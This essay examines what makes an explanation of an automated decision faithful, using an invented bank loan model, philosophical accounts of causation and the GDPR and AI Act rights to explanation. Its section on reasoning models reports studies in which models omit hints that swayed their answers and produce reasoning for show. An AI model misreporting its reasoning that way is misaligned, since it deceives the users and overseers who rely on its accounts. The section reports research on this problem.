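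Raatikainen thinks we can do without even that law. If a king would not have declared war without believing that his neighbour was planning an invasion, the belief was a cause of the war. This is the interventionist idea of causation, which von Wright helped to develop. In the same book, he proposed that p is a cause of q if we could bring about q by doing p. His argument against treating reasons as causes therefore relied on the claim that causation requires laws, although his own theory of causation did not obviously require them.

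*Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for making the causal view dominant again, but his argument has a gap. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the reason has to cause it in the right way, which is hard to specify.

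In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks several opponents of the causal view have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the view with a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. This argument is persuasive, and it is compatible with von Wright's observation that a reason must also make sense of what it explains.

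### Two models that refuse the same people

A scoring model has no motives, but a version of Davidson's problem still arises. Suppose the bank adds a field for new electricity accounts, and in every file it has received, the number of new accounts equals the number of recent moves. Model A is the old formula, which deducts 0.9 for each move and ignores the accounts. Model B deducts 0.9 for each new account instead, so the two models have refused exactly the same people.

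"We refused you because you moved" fits both records. But if we set the number of moves to zero and change nothing else in the file, model A's score rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while model B's stays at 0.1. The explanation is therefore correct for model A. For model B, it cites a fact about the applicant that could have counted against them but did not. Grimsley would call it a "how-possibly" explanation of model B's decision, rather than a "how-actually" one.

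The difference will matter as soon as someone moves in with a partner who already has an electricity account. One could discover it by changing a single field or reading the weights, but not from any record of past decisions.

Model C is different. It calculates the income that someone with the applicant's record needs:

required income = 18,000 + 20,000 × missed payments + 18,000 × recent address changes

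It refuses anyone who earns less than the required income, which for this applicant is 56,000. Model C agrees with model A on every possible file, so no one could tell them apart by changing the file. Ylikoski calls this alternative constitution, in which two things have the same capacity for different underlying reasons. An engineer repairing the system would need to know which model it was. The applicant would lose little by not knowing, because the same changes to the file would have got the applicant the loan under either model.

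### What would have had to be different?

Someone who accepts several kinds of dependence can still ask for a single theory of explanation. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores how to loosen his causal theory to get one. An explanation would still have to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, but the answers could rely on generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons instead of being about interventions.

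Reutlinger's version keeps the three requirements of Woodward's causal theory almost unchanged, but does not require an intervention and allows an explanation to give the explanandum only a probability. Reutlinger then calls a dependence causal only if it has all the usual marks of causation, such as running in one direction, including in time, and holding between distinct things.

Here is what the test gives for the loan:

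| Explanation | What would have had to be different | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: the file recorded a missed payment | An entry of 0, giving a score of 1.1 | Causal |
| Mathematical: the formula gives 0.1 for these entries | Other entries, weights or both | Mathematical in the formula, causal in the computer that ran it |
| Selected function: the bank kept the deduction because it reduced defaults | No such effect, so that the managers dropped the deduction and the score was 1.0 | Causal |
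| Role function: the address term lets the system penalise moves | No such term in the formula | Constitutive for the system's capacity, causal for this refusal |
| Reason: an employee thought that movers were bad risks | No such belief, if she would then have approved the loan | Causal, though the belief must also make sense of the refusal |
| Hermeneutic: a payment 35 days late counts as missed | A limit of 60 days | Constitutive for the category, causal once the bureau records it |
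| Structural: short leases make tenants move | Longer leases, and so perhaps no move | Causal |

Every row about this particular refusal includes a causal step. The non-causal dependences concern what the formula implies, what the system can do, and what counts as a missed payment. An explanation can combine causal and non-causal dependences. For instance, the 30-day rule explains why the late payment counted as missed, and the entry in the file explains how that led to a refusal.

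Philosophers still disagree about whether one theory can cover all these cases. Marc Lange argues that counterfactual dependence alone does not determine which of two facts explains the other, and that several recent theories fail to supply what is missing. Reutlinger admits that his theory has trouble with facts that could not have been otherwise. If someone explains a truth by citing the fact that 1 + 1 = 2, for example, it is unclear how we should imagine 1 + 1 not equaling 2 in order to say what would have happened then. This difficulty does not arise for the table, because the bank could have used different weights and the bureau a different limit.

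It can also be uncertain which parts of a system constitute a capacity. Baumgartner and Casini write in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that an influential theory of how to identify these parts met with decisive criticism, and that its successor is now gaining ground. For a network with billions of weights, it could be hard to say which of them constitute its tendency to penalise moves.

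### Weber's two requirements

In *Economy and Society*, Max Weber required, with good reason, that an explanation of social action be adequate both in meaning and causally. It is adequate in meaning if the motive and the action fit together in a way we recognise as typical, and causally adequate if experience shows that the motive probably does lead to the action. For example, the rules of arithmetic make it understandable that someone writes down the correct answer to a sum, but we can learn only from experience how often people do so.

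Weber thought that a regularity without an understandable meaning was merely a statistic, however exact it was, and that an understandable motive without evidence of its effect was merely a plausible hypothesis. The bank's formula provides only a statistic, because it records that borrowers who moved repaid less often but doesn't explain why. The loan officer's belief that movers lead unsettled lives is only a plausible hypothesis until someone checks it.

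The interpreter's imagined figures come closer to satisfying both requirements. In those figures, people who had lost a job or a home defaulted far more often than people who moved for work. It is easy to understand how losing a job could lead someone both to move and to stop paying. The figures fit that account but do not prove it, because the people who lost a job or a home may have had other problems before they moved. Still, the figures give the bank a reason to treat the two groups differently, which neither the original statistic nor the loan officer's intuition could provide.

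### Does causation depend on interpretation?

One could also reverse the critic's argument and say that causal explanations themselves depend on interpretation. Kungurtsev, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, argue that causal claims make sense only within the language of a particular field. In physics, equations can fully express a cause. In medicine, the case that smoking damages health rested on many statistical studies together with an account of what tar does to the body. In the social sciences, a causal explanation is often a long narrative, such as Weber's account of how Protestantism contributed to capitalism. Kungurtsev and colleagues therefore see hermeneutics as the right framework for studying how people understand causal claims.

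Kungurtsev and colleagues criticise software intended to discover causes by testing which variables in a dataset are statistically independent. The method assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables, which they say is rarely true. If the bank's records omit job losses, for example, such software might wrongly identify moving as a cause of default. Kungurtsev and colleagues also say they could not identify any study of real data in which all the required tests passed.

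This is a good reason to distrust the software, but it does not make causes a matter of interpretation. Setting the address field to zero raises the applicant's score by 0.9 whatever anyone thinks a move means. People interpret earlier, when they decide that a move across the street counts as a "move" and that a payment 35 days late counts as "missed". After that, they can still be wrong about what causes what.

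### What depends on the label

Lewis thought it pointless to argue about which information deserves to be called an explanation, and arguing about the word "causal" is similarly pointless. If the applicant learns that the bureau's limit is 30 days, or that the bank uses moves as a proxy for instability, the information is equally useful whether or not a philosopher would call it causal.

But the kind of dependence does determine what evidence is relevant. To find out whether a payment 35 days late counts as missed, one reads the bureau's rules and checks how its staff apply them, since data on defaults wouldn't settle the question. To find out whether such payments predict default, one needs that data instead of the rules. Checking the claim that nobody with this record can pass on less than 56,000 takes only arithmetic.

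An applicant's options also depend on which kind of claim they dispute. They can ask for a better comparison if it is a causal claim about borrowers, or ask the bureau to reconsider the rule or its application if it is a classification. A bank that gives a functional explanation still has to provide causal evidence that it keeps the deduction because of that function.

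## Must an explanation be true to the model's workings?

A bank could send its customers plausible explanations of its model's decisions that do not describe how the model reached them. Critics of non-causal explanation suspect that this happens often. They call such explanations rationalisations. Rationalisations lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did.

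### A network that narrates another's moves

Some researchers have produced rationalisations on purpose. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted to explain a Frogger-playing program "as if a human had performed the behavior". In Frogger, a frog has to cross a board full of cars and floating logs. Programs that learn the game by trial and error do not play it as people do, so the researchers did not expect ordinary users to follow the real reasons for the program's moves.

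Twelve people from three continents played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to particular moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to build a grammar that generates similar remarks, and used the grammar to attach a sentence to every possible combination of a position, a move and the resulting position. A second network learned to translate the combinations into sentences. On combinations it had not been trained on, it produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the board was. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17 to 20% of the time.

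The "right" sentence here is the one the grammar would have produced, so the test did not address why the program moved. The narrating network received the positions and the move, but none of the values the program used to choose. If the researchers had replaced the program with one that moved at random, the network would have produced the same sentence for the same move.

In a second experiment, people compared three robots that played identically. One gave the network's rationalisations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People found the rationalisations more satisfying. But neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the result does not show that people prefer an invented reason to a true one. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes this phase of the work as an "existence proof" that generating such rationales is technically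 feasible. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that they gave up some accuracy for speed, and thought that rationalisations might need deeper explanations alongside them.

### Possible reasons and actual ones

Grimsley objects that the narrating network shows only how the move could have come about. It gives a reason someone might have had, but a person affected by a high-stakes decision needs the reason that actually produced it. He adds that using one black box to explain another leaves two things to explain instead of one.

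The second complaint is weaker than the first. People can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works, as long as its readings match the temperature. The problem with the narrating network is that its sentences do not match the reasons for the program's output.

Suppose the bank trains a network on thousands of letters its loan officers wrote, then uses it to write to each refused applicant based on the file and the decision. A letter might say, "We were concerned about your recent move." The network would write the same letter for both of the models with identical records, although one deducts points for moves and the other for new electricity accounts. The letter would be false for the second model, even if it sounded sensible.

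Grimsley accepts scientists' use of deliberate inaccuracies to help people recognise a larger truth, but objects that rationalisations conceal the truth. So his opponents need to say which inaccuracies are acceptable.

### Explaining as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023) that one can explain a system without revealing its workings. She draws on Niklas Luhmann, who held that people who communicate form their own thoughts in response to what the other says, rather than receiving the other's thoughts. Someone who explains an action therefore gives the listener more material to make sense of it, without revealing private thoughts or neural activity. The explanation succeeds if the listener "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate".

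People usually act first and explain afterwards, if anyone asks. Esposito thinks a machine's explanation can also come afterwards, from a separate process, and can be different for an engineer than for a customer. She considers it a double standard to demand more of machines than of people. She cautions that a successful explanation shows that users can make sense of the machine's output, but not that they will use its results well or that the consequences will be good.

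Esposito's argument succeeds against the demand for full access, because an applicant can object to a refusal without seeing the weights. But she also wants explanations to let users verify and contest what the machine has done, which requires the explanations to be about what it did. Suppose the model that penalises electricity accounts refuses an applicant, and the bank's letter gives a recent move as the reason. The applicant sends proof of having moved for work, the bank answers politely, and the exchange continues. This counts as a success by the standard of keeping communication going, but it wastes the applicant's time because the model never used the move.

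The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. If an employee says she refused an applicant because he had moved recently, but she approves others who moved just as recently, we stop believing that the move was her reason, even though we haven't looked inside her head.

### Metro maps and burnt houses

Páez starts from a stricter tradition, in which an explanation must be true to count as one, a requirement philosophers call the factivity condition. Páez thinks opaque models make this condition impossible to satisfy, and proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which allows some falsehood. A metro map, for example, is easier to use because it alters the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez describes such things as "true enough" for a purpose, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher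 Catherine Elgin.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives an opposing example, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly does not understand why it burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

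Both examples are convincing, and they do not conflict. Newton's theory is wrong by amounts too small to matter for a bridge, so the engineer can still find the part that failed. The homeowner, however, is wrong about the thing he wanted to know. A letter that gives the move as the reason, when the model responded to an electricity account, is wrong in the same way as the homeowner's belief.

Páez sets three conditions on a surrogate model, a simpler model that people use to understand an opaque one. It must match the original closely enough, come with enough information about where it fails, and be comprehensible to its intended users. In his later chapter, he adds that people show they understand a system by what they can do with that understanding, for instance by working out what the system would do in a different case.

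Many explanations fail this test. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), which Páez describes, participants received advice from a system along with different kinds of explanation. Rules helped them identify the factor that had decided the advice, but did not help them predict the advice in new situations. Participants shown examples of what would have changed the advice did no better at either task than those given no explanation. Páez also cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated explanations using such examples, only 36 of which tested them with users.

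One weakness of Páez's test is that people can pass it for the wrong reason. For example, someone could correctly predict the electricity-account model's decisions by counting moves. So the new cases have to include some in which the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

### When a falsehood is an idealisation

Fleisher defends post hoc explanations, which a separate method or simpler model produces after the decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, first puts the rationalisation objection in its strongest form:

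1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide much understanding.
4. Therefore, post hoc explanations do not provide much understanding.

He grants the first two premises, since a simple model that matched the original perfectly could replace it. He rejects the third because scientific models have the same two defects and still help people understand something real. For example, the ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules did not interact, and a well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

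Fleisher calls such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations, and gives three marks that distinguish them from mistakes. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They flag factors that make no important difference, often by setting them to zero, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules. They also remove factors that do make a difference, so that one pattern stands out, as the bat model does to show the long-term benefit of returning favours. A mistake can also make a model simple, so these marks are not proof, and the model must also predict well.

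The bank's small network shows how this could work. It subtracts 0.6 for a missed payment, 0.5 for a move, and a further 0.8 for every bad mark after the first. Suppose a method like LIME returns this weighted sum for the refused applicant:

score = 0.8 + 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 1.4 × missed payments − 1.3 × recent address changes

The figures 1.4 and 1.3 appear nowhere in the network, and the sum leaves out the hidden neuron. But the sum correctly gives the applicant's score as 0.1. It also gives exactly the scores the network would give without the missed payment (1.5) or without the move (1.4). The sum is correct for every applicant with at least one bad mark.

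The sum goes wrong for people without a bad mark. An applicant with an income of 10,000 and a clean record gets 0.5 from the network, a refusal, but 1.3 from the sum, which would mean a loan. The sum is a good idealisation for the refused applicant with a bad mark if it comes with a note that it covers only people with one. Without the note, it would mislead anyone who applied it to a friend with a clean record.

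Fleisher's second and third marks create a difficulty when they occur together. If a chart of important features leaves one out, the reader cannot tell whether the feature makes no difference or its effect was omitted to keep the chart simple. Fleisher explains that LIME covers only small changes, so a large change in an omitted feature might still matter. An applicant would have to know that to read the chart correctly, which is a good reason to keep Páez's requirement that the limits of an explanation be stated.

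This defence does not cover the Frogger narrator. Fleisher's argument depends on LIME giving information about what made a difference to the model it explains, which LIME queries repeatedly. He is stricter still about explanations meant to give people the moral reasons for their treatment. If a bank tells someone that their income was too low, he writes, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision".

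An interpretive explanation can also be an idealisation. "The bank sees people who move often as unsettled" leaves out managers who never believed this and branches that ignored it. These omissions may be harmless if the belief shaped the form. But if the developer included the field only because the data were available, the explanation is wrong about why the field is there, and its simplicity does not excuse the error.

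### When methods disagree

Fleisher concedes that current explanation methods often disagree. LIME and SHAP both estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, but they may pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. For a large model, there is usually no known correct explanation to check their results against.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two checks on explanation methods. First, a method should give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases. Then, different methods should agree with each other. The consistency check comes first because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

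Ten methods that learned only from the bank's past files could all identify house moves as the cause when the model actually penalised electricity accounts. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons, such as one that reads old files and one that changes a single field and reruns the model. Researchers can also test a method on a model as small as the bank's, where they already know the correct explanation.

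Schuster and Boge accept that no explanation can be both as simple and as faithful as possible. They describe the choice as minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model. An engineer repairing the system should give more weight to discrepancy, while someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction may give more weight to size. A short letter can therefore be less exact than an audit, but the two should not name different causes.

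### What reasoning models leave out

A language model can describe its own reasons, which might seem to remove the need for a separate explanation method. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. To test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers have added hints to questions. If a hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

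Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more faithful.

Young extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 in graduate-level science, with and without six types of hint. One type suggested that the user favoured a particular answer. Others put the answer in metadata or offered a way to exploit the grading. In 41,832 runs, hints influenced the answer 10,276 times. The rate at which models acknowledged this influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.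 A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

These rates depend partly on the method used to judge whether a chain of thought has acknowledged a hint. Young had three automated methods classify the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was barely better than chance in one comparison. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large for these disagreements to explain, but the overall rate of 53.9% for those user-opinion hints is much less certain.

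Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers to the user. Some of the gap may arise because final answers are usually shorter than the working and omit much of it. A bank that based its letters on the final answers would often leave out something that the working mentioned. The working is also an imperfect record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

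Models may also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

This evidence comes from exam questions and puzzles, but the bank could run the same test on loans. If a branch manager adds "seems unreliable" to some files, the bank can run the model on each case with and without the note. If the note turns an approval into a refusal and the bank gives only a missed payment as the reason in its letter, it has left out what decided the case. The letter need not be false, because the missed payment may also have counted against the applicant. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that incomplete reasoning can still be useful to people who monitor a model. This seems right, but such reasoning is less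 useful to an applicant who has only one letter and cannot tell what is missing.

Ehsan and colleagues justified rationalisation partly by pointing out that people, too, often lack access to their real reasons and make up plausible ones. This is true, but models are much easier to check. Nobody can make an employee decide the same case again without having heard the applicant's accent, whereas the bank can change a model's input and rerun it in an afternoon. It is therefore reasonable to hold the model to a stricter standard, even if people would fail it.

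### Informing and persuading

Denis and Varenne (2022), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l’apprentissage machine*, distinguish a model's epistemic function, which is what it lets us know, from how people use it, which may be to persuade. An explanation of a machine-learning model is itself a model of that model, so the distinction applies to it too. They admit that function and use are never fully separate in practice, since a good argument also builds trust, but warn that an explanation can be more persuasive than informative.

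The satisfaction ratings in the Frogger study are evidence about use. Researchers could test whether an explanation also informs people by giving half the participants a false one that reads just as well. If both groups were equally satisfied, their satisfaction would not be evidence of what they had learned.

Denis and Varenne also point out that explaining how a predictive model works does not show that the model explains anything in the world. A clear account of the calculation can even draw attention away from the choices behind the data. Someone who understands why a move lowers a score by 0.9 points may see no need to ask why a move across the street counts.

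An explainer can persuade people with true explanations. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when the explainer chooses among true explanations to suit itself. Under the bank's original formula, which grants a loan at a score of 0.9 or above, the refused applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, without the move, or with an income of 56,000. A bank that wants to avoid questions about its address field can mention only the missed payment. Every letter would be faithful to the model, but no applicant would learn that moving affects the score.

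Páez says that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it ethically better to give people explanations that aim at understanding than advice on how to get a different result. One reason to agree, as the loan example shows, is that someone giving advice must decide which change to recommend, and the formula does not determine that choice.

An auditor might find such a policy by collecting the refusals that would have been reversed by correcting either bad mark alone. If nearly all the letters mentioned the missed payment, the choice would not be random. But it might still be innocent, because a rule of always naming the largest deduction would produce the same letters. The bank could avoid suspicion by listing every change that would have been enough on its own. That takes three lines with three fields, but with hundreds of features someone has to choose which changes to list, and the bank should at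 least publish the rule it uses.

### Checking without opening the model

Functional and interpretive explanations make claims about managers, records and customs as well as about models. Many of these claims can be false, and many can be tested without looking at a single weight:

| Claim | What would count against it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bank bought the model to reduce defaults | A contract or minutes that give another aim | Documents |
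| The score is only advice to staff | Staff almost never overrule it | Records of decisions |
| The bank keeps the deduction for moves because it reduces defaults | The managers kept it after it had stopped helping | Loan results, the managers' reviews, and test runs without the deduction |
| The number of moves stands for an unsettled life | The developer chose it only because the data were available | Emails, old files and interviews |
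| The bank refused this applicant because of the move | The model still refuses when the file shows no move | Permission to run the model |
| The hidden neuron makes later bad marks count for more | Setting it to zero changes nothing | Access to the network's parts |

Only the last row requires examining the model's internal workings, which is a good answer to the charge that non-causal explanations are by nature rationalisations. They have to be true to what they describe, which is often an institution rather than a calculation.

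Functional and hermeneutic explanations still need a link to the individual decision. Consider an applicant with an income of 15,000, no missed payments and one recent move. The score is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the move, the score would have been 0.75, and the bank would still have refused. Suppose the bank explains that it regards people who move often as unsettled, and that its deduction for moves keeps losses down. Both statements could be true and well supported by the bank's files, but they would be wrong as an explanation of this refusal. Running the model once with the address field set to zero would show this.

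However, tests from outside can refute a proposed reason but may never reveal one that nobody thought of. A checker can try every change to the bank's three fields, but has to guess what to change if a model reads every transaction in a customer's account. A harmless-looking pattern of payments could then determine the outcome of thousands of cases before anyone tested it, so there is a strong argument for looking inside such a model as well.

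Nearly all these checks also depend on documents, records or access that the bank has and the applicant does not.

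## What affected people and the law require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people subject to automated decisions, such as the applicant the bank refused, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that the plain wording grants such a right, while Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation does not.

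### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found against the agency, which had neither given CK the required information nor adequately explained why it could not, according to the Court of Justice's press release. The court enforcing this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency should do in practice.

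The Court of Justice ruled that CK could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen). The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an agency that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must refer the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

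The invented bank could probably comply by explaining in a short letter that it used the applicant's income, payment record and address history, and that any one of three changes would have secured the loan: no missed payment, no move, or an income of 56,000. This explanation is causal and does not include the reason moving house counts against anyone. One could read "principles" as covering that reason too, but the Court's own example of an adequate answer does not include it.

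The words "actually applied" matter as well. They rule out letters from a network that has only learned to write plausible reasons.

The right covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, which leaves a gap. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, explain that on a common reading, a decision falls outside the rule if a person with the authority to depart from the score really reviews the case, even if that person may trust the machine too much. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed this gap by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling helps people whose lender buys scores from an agency. It is less clear that it helps our applicant, whose bank runs its own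 model and could say that an employee makes the final decision.

### The role of the system

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those that score people's credit, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, but not those that detect financial fraud.

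Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86 the only true individual right in the act. They trace it to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. The right to an explanation still applies when an employee makes the final decision. The act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on a system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner think the right should cover any use that is liable to influence the result substantially. According to the preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

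An account of a system's role is partly a functional explanation, close to what Yao calls a Role-explanation. An honest account would include how often employees overrule the score. The main elements of the decision would presumably be the income, the missed payment and the move, so this half of the right is again about causes.

It is hard to say whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It postponed the main obligations for systems like credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the text published by the Council of the European Union postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter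 IX. Going by that wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

Two other provisions complicate this. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An amended transitional rule also exempts systems that were in use before the postponed chapter applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt every private lender's current scoring system from Article 86 until the lender significantly redesigns it after December 2027. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.) A court might reject that reading, because the stated reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and a bank can explain a refusal without either.

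For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, although it may also change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

French law adds a duty for public bodies, which Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, describe alongside the European ones:

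| Law | What a person can ask for | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Mainly causal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Role function, plus the main causes |
| French data-protection act, for decisions by public bodies | How the system processed their case, in detail and in an intelligible form | The procedure, step by step |

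None of these laws expressly entitles the applicant to know what the address field is for or how the bank interprets a move. Hildebrandt goes further than these laws, demanding that people be able to dispute the proxies used to describe them.

A legal duty to explain a decision does not ensure that anyone can explain it. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on French agencies that calculate benefits with written rules rather than machine learning. The agencies could not explain their own results because programmers had been patching the code for decades each time the law changed.

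### Feeling informed and being able to act

Laws give little information about which explanations people find helpful. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a self-driving car did in 14 traffic scenes, then had 382 people judge the explanations. People rated explanations that gave the car a purpose significantly higher than those that described what would have happened in different circumstances. The best predictor of an explanation's rating was how purposeful it seemed.

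This is good evidence that people like explanations by purpose, at least for driving, where it is natural to say a car changed lanes to reach its exit. It is less clear that someone refused a loan would prefer "to keep our losses down" over "because of your missed payment". The explanations came from people who had watched the scenes, so an explanation people liked could still be wrong about how the car's software chose its route.

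People sometimes accept reasons that contain no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person wanted to make five copies, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", and 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush. For 20 copies, 24% agreed with or without the uninformative reason, and 42% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush.

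*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people, split into three groups, used a program that recommended food. One group got no explanation, one got an empty explanation and one got a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with roughly ten people in each group, the study was more likely than not to miss a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, which is already a large effect. The photocopier results also suggest that an empty reason may work less well on people who have been denied something important, like a loan.

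In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) later found a related problem with real explanations. They gave people advice from an AI system on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but they did no better at the tasks than with the advice alone.

So asking people whether they feel informed is a poor test. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, which depend on the situation and can be tested directly. For the refused applicant, the useful abilities might be to notice a mistake in the file, to predict whether an application next year would succeed, and to argue that some field should not count. The bank's letter with three possible changes would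 help with the first two. To argue against a field, the applicant also needs to know what it is supposed to achieve. Researchers could compare two letters by giving each to a different group and testing both groups on these tasks, instead of asking which letter was clearer.

### Taxpayers, heart patients and ship inspectors

In *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, Pégny (2020), working with Etalab, the French government's open-data task force, looked at three algorithms used by the French state.

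The first calculated the housing tax, which France has since abolished for main homes. It used only rules, such as a 10% allowance for each of the first two dependants and 15% for each one after that, and contained no machine learning. Even so, a member of parliament told a hearing in 2017 that he had never understood his own bill and could not estimate how moving house would change it. The tax authority published the source code and the algorithm, according to an official answer to the Assemblée nationale, but few taxpayers could have used either.

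Etalab held two workshops at which people listed what they thought were the tax's ingredients. They also discussed what the list left out, such as living near public transport, which made no difference to the bill although local authorities use the tax to help pay for transport. Pégny also points out that one can accept an ingredient and still question its value. Someone may agree that taxpayers in overseas territories should get an allowance but ask why it is 50% and not 60%. Pégny found no answer in the public documents. The bank's applicant could similarly accept that a move should count but ask why it subtracts 0.9. The answer is that this number fitted the old loans best. Pégny expects laypeople to find this kind of answer hardest to follow, because everyday reasoning involves nothing like statistical tuning.

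Officials reported receiving only one or two complaints a year about how they calculated taxes, usually from retired mathematics teachers, and none after they introduced online calculators. Pégny doubts that the lack of complaints shows that people understand the calculations, since they may have given up.

His second case was the score that ranks patients waiting for a heart transplant. The rules are simple to program, but they use about 40 variables, and surgeons who work with the score typically remember only 10 to 20 of them. When Pégny read the documentation, he wondered why a heart score included a measure of kidney function. A researcher working on the system explained that failing kidneys are both dangerous in themselves and a sign of a failing heart. Someone could list every input and calculate its effect without learning this. Pégny argues that the rest of the account means little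 without an explanation of what the variables stand for.

Other parts of the heart score are moral choices. The French system gave priority to patients under 18, and later also to those between 18 and 25, whom the earlier rule had left at a disadvantage. It excludes adults with less than a 50% chance of surviving for a year after the operation. Pégny also reports why the designers automated the ranking. An earlier system allocated hearts to hospital teams rather than to named patients, and teams traded favours over whose turn it was. Doctors also had to decide within 20 minutes, often at night. No analysis of the system's inputs and outputs would have revealed these reasons for having it.

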